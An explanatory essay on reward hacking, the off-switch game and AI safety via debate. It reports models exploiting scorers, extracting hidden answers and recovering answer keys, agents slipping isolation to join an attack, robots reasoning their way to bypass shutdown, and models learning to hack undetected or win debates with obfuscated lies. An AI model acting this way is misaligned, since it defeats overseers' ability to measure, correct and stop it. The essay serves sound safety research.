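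The reassuring theorem also requires the error to be independent of the true reward, so light tails alone are not enough. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this condition. In their example, only outputs of roughly average quality have errors. The highest learned rewards then come almost entirely from those outputs, so selecting for a higher score stops improving quality even though every tail is light. This may explain why Leo Gao and colleagues found in earlier experiments that optimising too much against small reward models made results worse.

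The measurements are therefore evidence against one route to failure in two reward models from around 2024. They don't show that reward hacking is rare, and they don't apply directly to systems whose reward comes from automated tests.

### Rates of cheating in 2025 and 2026

Skalse and colleagues cite an early experiment by Alexander Pan and his co-authors, who wrote imperfect proxies for nine reinforcement-learning settings and found reward hacking in five of them. Under the theorem, almost every imperfect proxy is hackable, so it gives no way to tell the five settings where hacking occurred from the four where it didn't.

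METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring of programming tasks. Asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer already stored by the scorer, returned it, and stopped the scorer from timing the program accurately. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its task collections. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked the reward in every run. METR thinks it may have missed cases.

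METR also varied the instructions for one task, running each version 20 times and recording whether o3's first response included a plan to hack the reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results. o3 planned to hack the reward in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% when METR asked it not to cheat. The rate fell to 70% when METR asked it not to "reward hack", a difference of only two runs, and rose to 95% when METR asked for methods the designer likely intended. In the shutdown tests, by contrast, an instruction to comply reduced o3's resistance to 2%, so a model may respond well to instructions about one kind of misbehaviour but ignore them about another.

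Rogero also collects results from 2026. METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode. Cursor, which makes programming software, had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as finding a known answer rather than working it out. Anthropic documented two successful and sixteen failed attempts by Opus 4.6 to recover the answer key to a web-research test.

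These percentages are not comparable because METR's 80% is a share of all attempts, including failures, while Cursor's 63% is a share of successes. Some of the tasks may also be unusually easy to exploit or unusually hard to solve honestly. None of the figures gives the probability that a model will cheat on an arbitrary task.

Cheating can also distort measurements of what models can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes successfully half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

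| How METR counts attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from how METR treats runs in which the recorded score (the proxy) did not reflect whether the model solved the task as intended (the true aim).

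In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security evaluation found a way to communicate despite measures to isolate them, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked.

### What would have predicted the cheating

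In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that developers could usually avoid reward hacking. By 2026, reports of it had become common. The hackability theorem can't explain this change, because it was true the whole time. It also can't explain why o3 cheated at least 43 times as often on one collection of tasks as on another, since almost any imperfect score is hackable in both.

Knowing how a model was trained is more useful. METR notes that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high reward, including successful cheating, and that METR's tests probably resemble the environments in which developers train models to get high scores. The models receive no reward during these tests, so METR treats their cheating as a habit carried over from training. Turner draws the same distinction between a training signal and a goal.

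The set-up also suggests that cheating should be more common when the model can see how it is scored. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. METR offers two other explanations, that the tasks were harder and that they ran with different supporting software. Researchers could isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function by giving the same model the same tasks, with the function visible in half the runs and hidden in the rest.

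Some experiments do examine training. Rogero describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, that tested what o3 does when human instructions conflict with what the grading algorithm rewards. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured what the grader rewards. Rogero also reports a finding that hacking rates are higher in models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces hacking. A developer could use these findings to decide what to change, whereas the theorem's conclusion would be the same before and after the change.

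Even a good understanding of training doesn't yet let us reliably predict how often a model will hack. Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another benchmark found the same pattern, but with Claude models as the exception, and a third found that more capable models hacked less. Part of the explanation for o3's behaviour also became available only after METR had seen which tasks it exploited.

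The theorem does help with design, because it shows that designers can't expect to find a simplified reward that is safe to optimise however the optimiser behaves. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the available policies, limiting optimisation, or using methods that don't maximise a reward. Even one bad switch matters in this kind of worst-case reasoning, because a capable optimiser may search for it.

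A developer who penalises every hack that a monitor detects may only teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that current models cheat openly, since this suggests that evaluators would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if a future model cheated much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

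## The proof that an uncertain robot lets itself be switched off

If almost any reward that developers write down can be hacked, one response is to build agents that never treat a written reward as final. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that tries to do what a person wants without being sure what that is. They proved that, under certain conditions, such a robot has a reason to let the person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off.

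The game is a small case of a framework that the same researchers set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what earns it and has to learn from the human's behaviour. Later papers call such games assistance games.

### Act, switch off or ask

The robot is considering one action, such as booking a hotel for its owner. The action is worth U to the human, and U may be negative. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

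- It can act without asking, which yields U. This option stands for every way of bypassing human oversight, including disabling the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0, the same holds for the averages:

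E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the most the robot can expect without asking, so deferring is never worse. Deferring is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the human blocks the action in the bad case. The robot expects to gain 2 by deferring, even though it is 90% sure the action is good.

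This "for all" result holds for every distribution over U, so it needs no measure over goals, unlike the claim that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Its weak points are its assumptions that the robot wants what the human wants and that the human always answers correctly.

### The value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a standard theorem of decision theory, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, traces to I. J. Good and several earlier writers. Suppose an agent must choose an action f, and can first learn which of several events E has occurred. Then

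Σ p(E) · max E[U(f) | E] ≥ max E[U(f)],

where the sum runs over the events and each maximum is over the available actions. The left-hand side is the expected value of learning first and then choosing, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing now. Learning can't lower the expected value because the agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. In the off-switch game, the human's answer reveals whether U is positive.

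The theorem assumes a single agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. It also assumes that learning is free and leaves the agent's options and values unchanged. In some games with more than one player, extra information can hurt a player, as Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) point out in *Value of information in noncooperative games*. For example, when moving first is an advantage, a player who moves second can lose by seeing the first player's move. Assistance games avoid this problem by giving both players the same payoff.

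The answer must also depend on U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only half of 7, so the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress this difference between a person and a random failure, because the robot defers only to a source it expects to know better than it does.

### When the human makes mistakes

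Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e.

This falls below 7 once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. The limit is much lower if the robot is more confident.

| Robot's probability that the action is bad | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
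|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people err less when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human allows the good action 88% of the time and the bad one 2% of the time, so deferring is worth about 7.9. With β = 10, the figures are 73% and 12%, and deferring is worth about 6.3, less than acting. The researchers think it is sensible for a robot not to defer in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

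Neth gives an example in which a very small error rate makes asking worse than acting. A robot called Rob thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its owner, Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Her answer could mislead because Rob mishears it, or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

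The value-of-information theorem still holds here, so Rob still values information. But learning Alice's answer differs from deferring to it, because a robot that defers gives up the option of acting after a "no". Suppose the human in the earlier example errs a quarter of the time. After a "no", the action is still good with probability 0.225/(0.225 + 0.075) = 75%, so taking it is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. A robot that is free to choose would therefore act despite the "no".

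Sometimes a mistaken human would want to be overruled. Clark cites a result by Smitha Milli and her co-authors that if people aren't perfectly rational, an agent acting on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows literal orders. But this requires the agent to have good beliefs about those preferences. Neth argues that the off-switch game was attractive because designers find it hard to write down the right reward and hoped that a deferential robot would make this unnecessary. Once humans can err, whether the robot defers depends on its prior (its initial beliefs about U), and the right prior is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward.

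### A wrong prior

Suppose a programming error makes the robot rule out the −20 outcome. It is then certain that the action is worth 10, so it sees no benefit in asking the human, and if it thinks the human ever errs, it strictly prefers to act. In fact, the action is worth 7 on average, and asking a human who never errs would be worth 9.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with higher stakes. An AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% probability that the system has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human says.

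There is a 5% chance that the system is faulty and θ = 1, in which case the human loses 50. This lowers the expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown command that the system can choose to obey doesn't help, because a faulty system still calculates that carrying on is better.

If shutdown is instead hard-coded, the human can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which raises the expected value to 0.9. But a faulty system has a reason to avoid the situation in which the switch works, if it can. Rewarding shutdown generously makes even a system without faults shut itself down. Compensating the system for exactly what it would lose works only if getting around the switch leaves it worse off. Carey concludes that developers need a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that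 works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related objection, the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned everything it expects to learn about people's preferences, their answers are of no further use to it. A robot that foresees this could resist shutdown now, collect the remaining evidence and then act on its own conclusion. If its rule for interpreting the evidence is wrong, more evidence won't correct the rule.

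Yudkowsky and Russell debated this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that a robot becomes certain of something terrible only if its prior gave the truth zero probability, and that a robot unsure whether people would let it keep observing has a reason to ask them. He added that a robot whose final estimate was only 0.1% off would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves without help. Yudkowsky answered that any rule anyone can currently state would end up far from what people value.

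Russell is right about the theorem, which requires only that the robot keep some doubt about the sign of U and expect the human to resolve it. But the proof doesn't show designers how to choose a prior that preserves this doubt in a system that reasons about everything people care about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a version of this problem. In their model the human is the robot's only source of information, and they warned that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

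### What the human cannot see

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In the paper's example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code it has obtained is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

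| | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected value of this plan is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best joint plan therefore has the assistant bypass the off switch half the time, even though both players want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

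Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. Limited communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make possible a better plan in which the assistant defers less often.

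The assistant can solve this problem by telling the person everything it knows. If the assistant in the example could report which code it has, the person would run it only in the two favourable cases, for an expected value of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could safely leave every decision to the person. Telling the person everything is harder when there is too much information, or it is too technical, for a person to absorb, which is also when people would most want a working off switch.

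The finding that an uncertain robot may not let even a rational human switch it off is an existence result. It shows that games with this outcome exist, but not how common they are among the tasks people will give to AI systems.

### Repeated decisions and reluctant learners

The original game also lasts for only one decision, and the robot loses nothing by asking the human. *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes both assumptions. ("Corrigibility" means accepting correction, including shutdown.) Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad one, and the human orders it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action is bad, but it can do better by staying on and proposing the other action in the next round. A "wait" button restores deference because it lets the human reject a proposal without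 ending the game. An order to shut down then shows that no other proposal is worth making.

Questions also take up people's time. If each one reduces the payoff by c, deferring in the first example is worth 9 − c, so the robot should ask only if c is less than 2. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that would defer perfectly but be almost useless, because it asks whether it should shut down before it picks up each mug. They find it somewhat reassuring that when their agents don't shut down as told, they usually pause or seek more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected.

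Neth questions whether an AI agent would value learning. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them may turn down free information because it might be misleading. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also avoid information. Designers might choose such theories because many people are cautious in these ways.

Even an agent that maximises expected utility may doubt its own reasoning, because updating beliefs exactly by the rules of probability is computationally intractable in general and a real system could at best approximate it. If the robot in the first example expected to draw the opposite conclusion from the human's answer with probability r, deferring would be worth 9 − 11r, the same as if the human made the mistakes. Neth reports that for any probability of updating wrongly, however small, there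 is some situation in which the agent does best to refuse free information.

"Some situation" could still be very rare. Neth responds that a single failure to defer might be irreversible, and that misleading signals are common in everyday life. The first point is a good reason to want a guarantee. The second makes failures to defer plausible, but how often they happen also depends on the agent's confidence (see the table of error rates), and nobody knows how confident future agents will be.

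### A ground for hope and a design target

According to Neth, Russell's 2019 book treats the off-switch result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". The book describes the off-switch problem as the core of the problem of controlling intelligent systems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the principles behind the hope for provably beneficial AI: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

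The original paper makes a more guarded claim, that designs are safer when machines have "an appropriate level of uncertainty" about what they should achieve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot made more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more but achieves less, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They present the game as deliberately simple, and leave repeated decisions and errors in the robot's model to future work.

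Defenders can therefore reply that the theorem is a design target, not a claim about existing systems. Gleave writes that, to the best of his knowledge, the framework's creators never believed it solved corrigibility under the errors that Carey introduced. The defenders' reply is a fair answer to anyone who treats the counterexamples as refutations. As a target, the theorem identifies properties worth building, and the counterexamples help engineers see how accurate the prior and how reliable the human must be.

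The reply also removes most of the reassurance, because a design target is little evidence about systems that developers build in other ways. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result applies only to an agent that is already trying to optimise a human's utility function, and calls building one "a difficult open problem". It proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing the modified goal accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also builds in deference, using a small set of separate utility functions, and proves that they are sufficient in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. These approaches depend less on the agent's beliefs about human preferences, but developers would still have to get a trained network to pursue the specified goals.

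### Training an assistant to be unsure

Most chatbots aren't trained by a process designed to produce the uncertainty the proof requires. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages a model from asking clarifying questions or hedging, because it rewards single responses. Neth adds that nothing in the transformer architecture obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. A language model that stops when told to, as most did in the tests with signed requests, may have learned to follow such instructions without treating them as evidence about what people want.

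Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with explicit uncertainty about its goal. Their assistance game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a block-building video game. The assistant has to help a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. The assistant's network predicts both the plan and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

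An assistant trained with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method lost reward for placing wrong blocks, so it learned to build little or nothing. Improved versions of the method built at most about 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built about 27%. In a separate test with a simulated person, AssistanceZero reduced the number of building actions the person needed from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced it only to 241. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert.

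The assistant also learned from corrections. After it built walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. This resembles the off-switch game because the assistant treats an objection as information about the goal. But the players could only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, so the experiment didn't test whether the assistant would let anyone switch it off. The training and test houses also came from the same collection, which gave the assistant a nearly correct prior. No one can draw a similar sample of everything people want from a general assistant.

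To extend the method to chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play a user with a hidden task and a second model judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions before acting. They expect less deception than with human ratings, because fooling the simulated user wouldn't fool the judge. However, the judge's score would also be a proxy, and the assistant could learn to exploit it.

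*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea more directly to language models. Its assistants represent a user's possible intentions in ordinary language and decide whether to ask a question by estimating how much the answer would help. The experimenters deliberately gave the assistant an imperfect model of the simulated user. This is a more realistic test than the original game, though asking a useful question is easier than accepting shutdown mid-task.

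The theory of how to train such agents is also incomplete. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), existing algorithms work well in experiments, but designing algorithms that provably learn to play assistance games optimally "remains open". Finding the best joint strategy is computationally intractable in general, and the paper proposes a learning method for a narrower class, communication games.

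Researchers could test whether a trained assistant defers for the reason the theorem gives by varying how often the person's past answers had proved correct and how much the assistant already knew about the task. An assistant that treated a stop request as evidence would defer less to an unreliable person, and less when it was already confident. One that had learned a fixed rule to stop would comply at the same rate in every case. Many developers would prefer the fixed rule for an off switch.

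## The proof that debate lets a weak judge reach the truth

The off-switch game works best when the person can tell a good proposal from a bad one. That gets harder as AI systems take on work that people can't check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. They proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge with modest computing power can settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone.

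### The game and the theorem

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, a person asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for either answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge follows only one branch. If both debaters always choose their strongest move, that branch gives the same result as the whole tree.

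The theorem makes this precise for yes-or-no problems. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. Without an opponent, such a judge can only confirm answers that come with a short proof.

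The proof uses the fact that any PSPACE problem has an equivalent of the form

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(x₀, x₁, x₂, …) is true,

where H is a quick check. Alice chooses the "there is" statements, Bob chooses the "for every" statements, and the judge runs H. If the answer is yes, Alice has a good move whatever Bob replies. If it is no, Bob can always defeat her. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at very little of the debate, an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

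Optimal play means that neither debater ever misses a winning move, although finding one may take exponentially many steps. The theorem also assumes a judge that suits the problem and never makes a mistake. It describes an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own. Training yields one of many possible models, and the proof doesn't show that this model will play anything like the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues list this as a separate hope. They worry, for example, that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies, and then start losing to liars. They call the complexity results "analogies only" and say that debate depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

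Their own experiment came close to optimal play by having the debaters search for good moves instead of training them. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each chose its pixels by simulating 10,000 continuations per move, with full access to the judge. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but chose correctly 88.9% of the time after a six-pixel debate. If the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start, the figure fell to 74.4%. The honest debater had an advantage here, but neither debater could lie about a pixel's value.

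### Twenty correct choices in a row

Suppose Alice gives a false result for a computation of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps. Bob asks for the state of the computation halfway through. At least one half must contain an error, so Bob chooses a half that does, Alice gives the state at its midpoint, and they continue. After twenty rounds, one step remains, and the judge checks it. If Bob ever chooses a half with no error, all the remaining steps are correct and Alice wins.

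If Bob chooses correctly with probability p in each round, independently of the other rounds, he exposes the lie with probability p²⁰.

| Bob's chance of choosing correctly in each round | Chance of exposing an error in about a million steps (20 rounds) | In about a billion steps (30 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 95% | 36% | 21% |
| 99% | 82% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 97% |
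| 100% (optimal play) | 100% | 100% |

If Bob's errors are independent across rounds, he has to choose correctly about 99.7% of the time in each round to succeed in 95% of the twenty-round debates. If he instead fully understood 95% of arguments and always chose correctly in those, he would expose at least 95% of lies.

Debate could still reward honesty even if Bob usually fails to expose a lie. If he is 95% accurate in each round, a lie survives 64% of the time, while a true answer always survives if the judge makes no mistakes. Alice therefore does better by telling the truth, if she knows it. But the verdict on a single answer would offer little protection, because most false answers would pass.

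### Flaws that neither side can find

The 50% row describes a real difficulty. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

A simple example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The liar claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but would have to factor the number to find out which one and to keep choosing correctly as the ranges shrink. No known method can do that in a reasonable time, so the honest debater can only guess.

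The judge can't reject an argument whenever the opponent says it must contain a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long and correct argument. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell a flawed argument from a correct one, because almost every step in the flawed argument is also correct. Barnes and Christiano think the judge might recognise the trick in the prime example, because testing whether a number is prime is so much easier than factoring it. They could find no such clue in the physics arguments.

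Barnes and Christiano also describe a general way to build these arguments. The liar repeatedly adds a plausible subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has many false assumptions to argue from. They conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, judges can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify.

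The original theorem still holds, because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor the number. But the human experiments show that the problem extends beyond one special case, though they don't measure how often trained models would use this strategy.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as the task grows, so a person could check a contract of any length by reading a fixed number of its sentences.

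In exchange, the debaters must be able to write out their full reasoning in steps that a person could check. The liar in the prime example would have to write out a check of every possible divisor, which is impossible for such a large number. The honest debater can give the short proof that the quick test works.

The same requirement limits what honest debaters can prove. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short in a form an AI can judge may be far too long to produce in a form that people can judge. For example, if the number of steps is cubed, 10,000 steps become a trillion. A model may also know something from experience without being able to give an argument that a layperson can follow.

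### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to write everything out by changing the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns them probabilities and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim for further debate and earns a reward if she correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

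Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false but neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false and still maintain that one of them is. Alice has to guess, so she will probably choose a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01, so obfuscation helps her very little.

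The theorem shows that an honest estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's can hold down the prover's average reward, even if her argument is obfuscated. But an honest prover is sure to do well only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ · ε. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of a hundred subclaims is false has ρ = 100.

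The protocol rejects arguments that are correct but unstable. This is safer than accepting false ones, but it makes debate less useful for the long chains of reasoning that people would most want help with.

Even stable arguments may give a weak training signal. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d levels of subclaims. Repeatedly halving the million-step computation gives ρ = 2 and d = 20, so the guaranteed reward is only about one two-millionth, while the final round alone can give a reward of up to 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect large savings over writing out the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each level. Halving doesn't meet this condition because ρ and the number of subclaims are both 2.

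The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which was in the definition of stability. The new version proves that if the conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. This holds in every approximate equilibrium where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob gives his best response. Training still has to reach such an equilibrium, and the human judgement at the end still has to be right.

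### What judges gain from reading a debate

Two papers from 2024, both summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), tested language models as debaters. Khan and co-authors used questions about a text that only the debaters could read, and found that debate helped the judge more than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Kenton and co-authors then used mathematics, coding and logic problems in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and found smaller gains. Khan's set-up tests whether debaters can bring decisive evidence to the judge's attention, while Kenton's comes closer to testing whether a judge can use the debate to check reasoning, as the theorem requires.

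Elasky and colleagues also gave the judge full information. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's score over consultancy. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in the judge's score, in percentage points |
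|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less once a critic joined. These experiments test the premises that an honest critic can find the flaw and that the judge can confirm it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

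Human judges can also start with false beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate corrects them in experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, each making three statements of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). In a version that combined several people's weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

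AI judges had mixed results. Without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help.

The human results support the idea that debate can correct a mistaken judge. But on questions with two possible answers, the people were still wrong more than 40% of the time after reading a single debate. The theorem assumes that the judge is always right about the final step, and these debates stopped after three statements each, perhaps well before reaching a step simple enough for a layperson to judge reliably.

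### Learning to win without learning to be right

All these tests used models that had already been trained. Training adds another difficulty, because the debaters have to discover what persuades the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know the judge's rule and see only one verdict after each debate. The paper proves that in some cases opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes.

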